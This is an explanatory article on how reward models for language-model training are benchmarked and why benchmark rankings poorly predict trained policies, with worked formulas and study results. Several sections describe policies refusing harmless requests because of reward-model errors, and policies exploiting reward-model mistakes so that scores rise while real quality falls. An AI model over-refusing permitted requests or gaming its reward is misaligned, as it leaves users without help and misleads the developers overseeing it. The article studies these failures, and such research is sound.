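# What English reward-model benchmarks miss: other languages, images and safety

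## What reward-model benchmarks measure

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous amount of writing. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Much of this stage depends on a score for how good an answer is. For a sum or a computer program, a checker can supply the score by testing whether the result is correct or the program passes its tests. No such checker exists for a condolence letter, or for deciding whether to answer a risky question. For tasks like these, developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect the answer's quality.

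Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known procedure built on such scores. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy may therefore learn the reward model's mistakes. The direct way to choose between two reward models is to train a policy with each and compare the results, but that is expensive, so people mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts whose answers someone has already sorted into better and worse. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released the first toolkit of this kind, RewardBench, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, and several later tests reuse its prompts.

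### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models on two datasets, one with about 80,000 pairs and the other with about 270,000.

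A label says only which answer won, and the reward model has to output a number for each answer separately. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

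Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It does this by lowering the loss log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)) for each pair, which is near zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's.

If the chosen answer gets 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the formula gives the chosen answer an 82% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.20. Swapping the two scores lowers the chance to 18% and raises the loss to 1.70, so the pair has a much larger effect on the model's parameters. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, because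 training never compared them.

### Classifiers and judges

A classifier reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and use the number at the last token (word piece) of the answer as the score.

A generative judge reads a prompt and one or more answers, then writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a typical judge, which works through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then writes a helpfulness score for each and a further score that ranks them. This reasoning takes far more computation than producing a classifier's single number. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by reasoning only when needed.

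*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes single-number reward models as efficient and low in variance but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns. It describes generative ones as harder to exploit but noisier. The best models of each kind have had similar benchmark scores. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 table, a classifier came first with 89.0, and a judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 88.1. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 table, a classifier with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1, and the best judge, with 72 billion, scored 82.1. Both tables predate the current generation of language models, so they are weak evidence about how today's judges would rank.

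### Three uses of the score

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 in their tests. A variant called rejection sampling keeps the top-scoring answers as examples for further training.

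Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, does change the model. The policy writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that beat expectations more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. Then the altered policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. To stop the policy from drifting anywhere the score happens to be high, developers subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize is

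$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart their answer probabilities are. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Malik and colleagues mostly used 0.05. Many recent systems replace PPO with a related method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

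Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model in the loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the policy that best solves the problem above, one can write the reward in terms of the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to that prompt. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a training rule with no separate reward model. The rule raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one. Developers use the reward model earlier, to label the answers. They sample two or more, score them, and take a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026)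 uses a generative judge's verdicts this way, in an online version of DPO that labels answers during training.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model's scores to pick the top answer in a batch, DPO labelling uses them to order answers, and PPO uses the numerical scores directly.

Automatic checkers have replaced reward models for some tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual division, in which deterministic checks score mathematics and code, while a language model grades open-ended tasks against a rubric, or list of explicit criteria, and the grades are combined into one reward. Learned reward models are still used alongside both. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training run sends each sample either to a checker or to a reward model. NVIDIA then trains a chat specialist mainly by RLHF, using a generative reward model that compares each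 answer with a fixed answer from another company's model and averages its scores over a rubric. The data for that specialist put extra emphasis on the problem of answers that mix languages. NVIDIA's specialists for images and video learn mainly from checks on whether the answer is correct.

*GLM-5* combines rules, single-number reward models and generative reward models for tasks including writing, role-play and translation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops single-number reward models. Its developers train the policy both to respond to prompts and to judge responses using rubrics, so a learned model still does the grading. Learned scores are now used mostly for chat, writing and similar work, where the language of the prompt matters a good deal.

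### How a test item becomes a score

One item in RewardBench 2 is the question of what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The chosen answer is that it is acute and scalene, and a rejected answer is that it is obtuse. In a two-answer test, the reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 1.9 and 0.4 count the same as scores of 1.9 and 1.8. Ranking accuracy is the share of items won, and a model that scored at random would win 50%.

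RewardBench 2 compares the chosen answer with three rejected ones. If the two additional wrong answers score −1.1 and 2.3, the reward model now fails the item because the 2.3 answer outscores the correct one, even though the model ranked the correct answer above the other two wrong ones. Random scoring gets 25% of items right. An accuracy of 55% is therefore close to guessing on a two-answer test and far above it on a four-answer test, which matters when comparing figures from different benchmarks.

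The lower score from random guessing leaves more room between guessing and the best models. Malik and colleagues report that leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, though not all of the drop comes from the format. RewardBench 2 also has new prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users' conversations with chatbots, and covers new subjects such as factual accuracy and precise instructions ("answer without the letter u").

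The test needs small adjustments for other kinds of reward model. A generative judge can pick the best of the four answers or rate each separately, and Malik and colleagues report whichever works better for that judge. For a policy trained with DPO, the tester computes the log-ratio in the formula above for each answer and compares the results. Lambert and colleagues used this method to rank ordinary chat models alongside purpose-built classifiers.

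The Ties section of RewardBench 2 also measures the size of the gaps between answers' scores. It has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model's result depends partly on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Ties has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, but it counts for a sixth of the final score because the six sections are weighted equally.

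### RewardBench as a template

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out preference pairs from earlier RLHF projects. Human annotators often disagree about such pairs, which Lambert and colleagues say limits accuracy to 60 to 70%. For RewardBench, they wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. They took most of the pairs from existing evaluations, and people then reviewed them by hand.

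| Section | Items | Where the prompts came from | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chatbots | a clearly stronger answer against a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench; LLMBar, a test built partly to fool language-model judges | small differences, or a polished answer to the wrong question |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, and a new set of prompts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | refusing against complying |
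| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (code in six programming languages) and PRM800K (competition mathematics) | a correct solution against a faulty one |

The sections add up to 2,985 items, but the paper's appendix gives 2,958, apparently with two digits swapped. All the items are single exchanges in English.

The easy chat pairs compare answers from models of very unequal ability, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Because reward models tend to favor long answers, Lambert and colleagues tried to keep the chosen answers no longer than the rejected ones, and for one subset they picked two models whose answers averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters. In the hard chat section, many rejected answers are fluent replies to a slightly different request. Starling-RM-34B, a classifier, got 96.9% on Chat but 31.3% on the hard section's LLMBar subset whose rejected answers come from a neighboring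 instruction. The second score is well below chance, so something about the wrong answers led the model to score them higher.

The mathematics items have a similar problem. The chosen solutions are reference answers, while the rejected ones come from a version of GPT-4, so the two can differ in style as well as correctness. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on the mathematics items but between 49% and 68% on the code subsets. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 72.5% on the mathematics, and another small classifier scored 4.3%. Such scores are hard to interpret as measures of mathematical skill. Lambert and colleagues themselves warn that the formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious cues.

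The overall score is an average of the section scores, with mathematics and code counting equally within Reasoning. The 2024 version adds a fifth section, made of older preference test sets, at half weight. That year's top model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets, for an overall score of 89.0. Under this weighting, a ten-point drop in a reward model's safety score lowers its overall score by only about two points.

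Three later benchmarks draw on RewardBench's pool of prompts, as Malik and colleagues point out, so oddities in the original items can carry over to them. The three are RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of answers, reWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases, and the multilingual M-RewardBench.

Lambert and colleagues left open whether reward models with higher RewardBench scores produce better policies after training, and later work has tested this mainly in English. A developer who uses the top reward model on an English benchmark to train an assistant for Korean or Swahili assumes that the ranking holds in that language and that the assistant's answers there improve with the score. Either assumption could be wrong. The same doubt applies to images, video and audio, for which RewardBench has no items. It also isn't obvious that a single safety score can predict whether a trained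 policy will refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or help with harmful ones (harmful compliance).

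## Why correct rankings need not produce a good policy

Ranking accuracy does not measure the gaps between scores, but the result of PPO training depends on those gaps and on how often the policy produced each answer before training. Two reward models can therefore rank every test item identically and still produce different policies.

### Where training with a KL penalty leads

PPO's objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution. It is the formula behind DPO, solved for the policy, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

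$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, recall that the KL distance is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. Substituting π* lets one rearrange the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

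Only the last term depends on π. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best π is π*.

Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Training that runs all the way to the optimum multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(score gap/β).

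With β = 0.5, consider a policy that starts out giving a good answer and a bad one equally often. If the reward model scores the good answer higher by 1, the odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the policy gives the good answer 88% of the time. If the gap is only 0.5, the odds are e to 1 and the policy gives the good answer 73% of the time. The reward model's accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the policy gives the bad answer more than twice as often with the smaller gap.

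The same formula applies when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the policy refuses a harmless request 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the reward model wrongly scores refusing above answering by 1. The formula multiplies those odds by 7.4, which raises the refusal rate to 65%. If the reward model had correctly scored answering above refusing by 1, the rate would have fallen to 3%. The effect depends heavily on the starting rate. If the policy had refused one time in 10,000, the same mistake would have raised that to only about seven in 10,000.

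These numbers depend on the ratio of the gap to β. At the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues mostly used, the optimal policy almost always gives the good answer when the gap is 1 or 0.5. The 88% and 73% figures then correspond to gaps of 0.1 and 0.05. A weak penalty also makes small reward errors more harmful. At this β, wrongly favoring refusals by 0.1 raises their share from 20% to 65%.

### Best-of-N with a biased reward model

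Best-of-N sampling has no β and ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, so shrinking them does no harm. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that a reward model is the best possible selector if it orders every answer correctly.

A consistent ranking error does a lot of harm, and more sampling makes it worse. Suppose the language model refuses a harmless request 10% of the time and the reward model always scores a refusal above an answer. The system then returns a refusal whenever the batch contains one. With N = 16, the chance that all sixteen responses are answers is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the system refuses about 81% of the time, compared with 34% when N = 4.

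This reward model could still score fairly well on a ranking test. Two of the language model's responses drawn at random have an 18% chance of being one refusal and one answer, and these are the only pairs the reward model has to rank incorrectly. If it ranks all the other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 82%.

### When a language shift cancels

Suppose a reward model scores Swahili text 2 points below English text of the same quality. If the prompt and all the candidate answers are in Swahili, each answer loses the same 2 points, so the odds formula gives the same result. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Best-of-N also picks the same answer under both.

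The shift also cancels, on average, during training. PPO subtracts an estimate of the prompt's expected score before each update, and GRPO subtracts the average score of the group of answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on reinforcement learning for AI agents, shows that because probabilities sum to one, a bonus or penalty shared by every answer to a prompt doesn't change the average update. A bad estimate of the expected score adds noise to individual updates but doesn't bias them.

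The cancellation fails when the answers to one prompt are in different languages. Suppose the policy replies to Swahili prompts in English 5% of the time, and the reward model gives English answers 1 point more than Swahili answers of equal quality. With β = 0.5, the share of English replies rises to 28%. With best-of-16, it rises to 56% if the language bonus outweighs any difference in quality. A test whose Swahili items contain only Swahili answers can't detect this, because none of those answers receives the bonus.

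Correctly ranking the answers to each prompt can still produce a poor policy if a developer applies one threshold to scores from many prompts. For example, a developer might keep every sampled answer that scores above 1 for further training. If English scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 16% of English answers pass. If Swahili scores follow the same curve but are all lowered by 1, about 2% of Swahili answers pass, even though they are just as good as the English ones. Keeping the best answer to each prompt instead avoids the problem.

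A reward model that handles a language poorly might still order the answers correctly but score them half as far apart. This shrinkage doesn't cancel in the formula. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β for that language, so the policy stays closer to where it started even though ranking accuracy is unchanged.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The odds formula describes the end point of training, but most real runs stop well short of it. Razin and colleagues studied how quickly quality rises before that point. They focus on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their scores. When both answers are equally likely, a gap of 1 gives a variance of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.0625.

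Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from how far each answer's score lies from the average. If all the likely answers score about the same, the updates are close to zero even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Halving the gaps between scores cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this minimum time by 59%. Because this is a lower bound, the actual slowdown may be larger.

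They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and another that misorders nearly every pair of answers but improves the policy quickly. The inaccurate one succeeds because it scores one very good answer far above all others. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, so the experiments are needed to test the idea on real language models.

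In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the 2024 RewardBench leader, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

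| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained with none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

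Measured by ArmoRM's scores, the squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models improved the policy more than ArmoRM did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement. Accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51, though that figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

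Accuracy still matters, and it matters more in longer training runs, where the gains from inaccurate reward models level off sooner and can reverse as the policy learns to exploit their mistakes.

A second experiment trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed by policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it also produced the largest rise in the scores it gave, but scores from ArmoRM, a separate reward model, didn't rise to match.

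If reward variance can differ this much between policies, it can presumably also differ between languages for the same policy. If a reward model's scores vary widely across English answers but only slightly across Swahili ones, training would then improve the English answers faster, and a training run of fixed length might change the Swahili answers little. Razin and colleagues didn't compare languages, so this is an extrapolation from their theory.

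### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying the scores to spread them out may not solve the problem of low reward variance. Razin and colleagues point out that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated updates, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise as well. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor doesn't change the result. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap.

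That helps when the order is right, but when it's wrong, a tiny mistake counts as much as a large one. Vojnovic and Yun derive formulas for the policy GRPO settles on when there are two possible answers. We can apply them to the harmless request above, with refusals starting at 20% and β = 0.5. GRPO's penalty has a slightly different form from PPO's, so the patterns are more comparable than the exact values.

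| Score gap wrongly favoring refusal | KL-penalty optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 65% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 65% | 87% |

At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, training with groups of two would bring the refusal rate to 97%. For large groups, they show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is equivalent to using a penalty of β times that deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

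Random error makes this worse. Suppose a typical quality difference between two of the policy's answers produces a score gap of 1 in English but 0.2 in Swahili, and each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward model then misorders about 1% of the English pairs and 32% of the Swahili ones. Without normalization, the updates from misordered Swahili pairs would be small because the score gaps are small. With normalized groups of two, each of these updates is as large as a correct English update. A ranking test might not reveal the problem, because if its Swahili pairs differ in quality five times as much as the policy's own answers do, the reward model ranks 99% of them correctly.

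Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for failures in training image generators. Reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and normalization magnified the differences. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes something similar in language-model agents. When every attempt in a group fails, only small differences in an auxiliary reward remain, and GRPO scales them up to full strength. Some researchers leave out the division, which brings back the problem of shrunken gaps. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), for example, uses unnormalized scores for every method it compares.

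### Which errors do damage

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but their effects on a policy vary widely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) classifies errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect. A wrong score also usually has little effect if it is still below the policy's current average score, because training makes that answer less likely anyway.

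Some errors in a reward model's scores can help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on these correct scores moves the policy to the mediocre answer, where it stalls. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored at −1, training moves the policy straight to the best one.

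Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't penalize a misranked item if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Knowing which errors are harmless in theory evidently helps only a little in choosing a reward model.

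The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on how they are distributed over prompts. Suppose β is again 0.5 and the policy initially refuses 20% of all harmless requests. The reward model correctly favors answering by 1 on 95% of these requests and wrongly favors refusing by 1 on the other 5%. If the errors are random, the policy can't learn which prompts are misjudged. It responds to the average gap, which is 0.9 in favor of answering, and refusals drop to 4% on both groups of prompts.

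The mistakes could also all fall on requests that use violent words innocently, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The policy can recognize these requests, and it learns to refuse 65% of them but only 3% of others. The reward model's accuracy is still 95%. The overall refusal rate is about 6%, which looks like a big improvement on 20%, but people who ask that kind of question get a much worse assistant than before. The same could happen with a language that makes up 5% of the prompts.

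This sort of weakness is easy to miss in a benchmark average. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table scored 98.4 on staying on topic but 66.3 on following precise instructions.

Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of prompt should help predict results, and there is some evidence that it does for best-of-N. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and treated each in turn as the true standard. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the quality of the mathematics answers that best-of-N selected, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Under PPO, however, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at just 0.15 with the results on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompt influence one another during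 PPO training, since they all change the same policy.

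## How English benchmarks were checked against selected outputs and trained policies

The surest way to check a benchmark is to use the reward models it ranks. Researchers have each model select answers or train a policy, then see whether the models with higher benchmark scores give better results. Training runs are expensive, so most of these validation studies cover few reward models and one small policy. The best-known ones date from 2024 and 2025, and most used only English prompts.

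### Selecting the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues ran a best-of-N study of 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval+), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), trivia (PopQA), following precise instructions (IFEval) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2). Each reward model picked one answer per prompt. Across the reward models, the average quality of these picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

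The benchmark's factuality section predicted the results best. Its mathematics section predicted the mathematics and code results well. The sections on staying on topic and on questions with several right answers were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

Two design choices help explain the high figure. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes any real relationship easier to see. The language model was also deliberately weak. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of the models' 16 answers were correct that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. Today's leading models are far stronger still, so the 0.87 might not hold for them on these tests.

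All seven tests have English prompts, and none measures safety. RewardBench 2 has a safety section, but the 0.87 is not evidence that its score predicts how safe the selected answers are.

### PPO training and shared lineage

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. A version its developers had trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The table shows seven of the 17 runs. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tests, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the PPO column.

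| Model the reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
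| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model that scored 72.9 was the best of the 17 at selecting answers, but training the policy against it with PPO left the policy at 54.5, almost where it had started. PPO with the reward model that scored 49.8 raised the policy to 60.2.

They differ mainly in lineage, the chain of models from which each one descends. The reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show this fairly clearly, because each has a counterpart trained from Tulu with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. In both comparisons, the Llama-based reward model scored higher on the benchmark but produced a worse policy, by about 3 points in one case and 6 in the other.

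Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training, so even a modest difference in lineage can apparently spoil a PPO run. Reward models built on a later version of Tulu worked well, producing policies that scored 59.8 and 59.9. A mismatch in data did less harm. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's preference pairs produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5, though the PPO prompts came from Tulu's pairs.

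In the published scores, RewardBench 2 performance correlates with policy quality at 0.72 across all 17 reward models. But the positive correlation depends entirely on three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately damaged by flipping training labels. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor policies. Among the same 14 reward models, RewardBench 2 performance still correlates positively with best-of-16 performance, at 0.66.

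Among the nine undamaged reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and data, benchmark scores ran from about 50 to 69, while the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The published table lists the same recipe for two of the nine, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point spread among policies could be noise. The benchmark identified broken reward models but couldn't separate decent ones from very good ones. Other benchmarks did no better. On the original RewardBench, the five mismatched reward models ranked highest, but their policies were worse than all nine policies from the matched models.

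Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. Perhaps a reward model from the policy's own lineage also separates the policy's typical answers more clearly, which would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that training on the policy's own answers raises reward variance. An overly strong KL penalty is an unlikely explanation, because the gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325. They advise copying the top reward model's training recipe and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage.

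That advice is harder to follow outside English, because a developer who needs a reward model that reads Korean well may have to use one built on another company's model. The tests of 17 reward models can't be used to estimate how much this would hurt performance. They covered only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into word pieces) as the Tulu policy, which excluded those built on families such as Qwen.

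Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference between best-of-N and PPO. They treated each of their ten reward models in turn as the true standard, so they could measure how much a policy loses by training on a different one, which they call policy regret. Suppose the starting policy scores an average of 1.0 on the true standard, a policy trained on that standard scores 3.0, and a policy trained on another reward model scores 2.5. The last policy gained 1.5 points where the second gained 2.0, or 75% as much. Across the 90 pairings of reward models, accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this percentage at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy could still produce very different policies.

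The study's ten reward models and its policy all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so differences in base model could not affect the results. Its ground truth is weaker than that of the other studies because it uses another reward model in place of human judgment.

Wen and colleagues also found that pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model compares better answers. If so, the easy pairs in a benchmark, where the rejected answer is obviously bad, are least informative about PPO. Taking the test answers from the policy itself didn't consistently improve the predictions.

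### Live votes on nine trained policies

Automatic tests approximate what users want, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked users directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers with such votes, plus 2,555 prompts with checkable answers.

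To validate their benchmark, Frick and colleagues picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked them with each reward model. For each prompt, they labelled the top-ranked answer as chosen and one picked at random from the ranking as rejected, then trained the Llama model on these pairs with DPO. The nine resulting policies differed only in the reward model used. The policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

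| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
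| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The untrained Llama model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no detectable improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Frick and colleagues compared many ways of scoring a reward model. Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, and they report a correlation of 77% for their benchmark. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, whose developers included some of the same researchers. The accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores across all nine reward models, but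 only 0.28 when the Athene models are excluded.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores across nine reward models, all from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. This suggests that by late 2024 the ranking of the top models didn't help in choosing which one to train with, which agrees with Malik and colleagues' results under PPO. Because the comparison covered only models near the top, it doesn't show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign.

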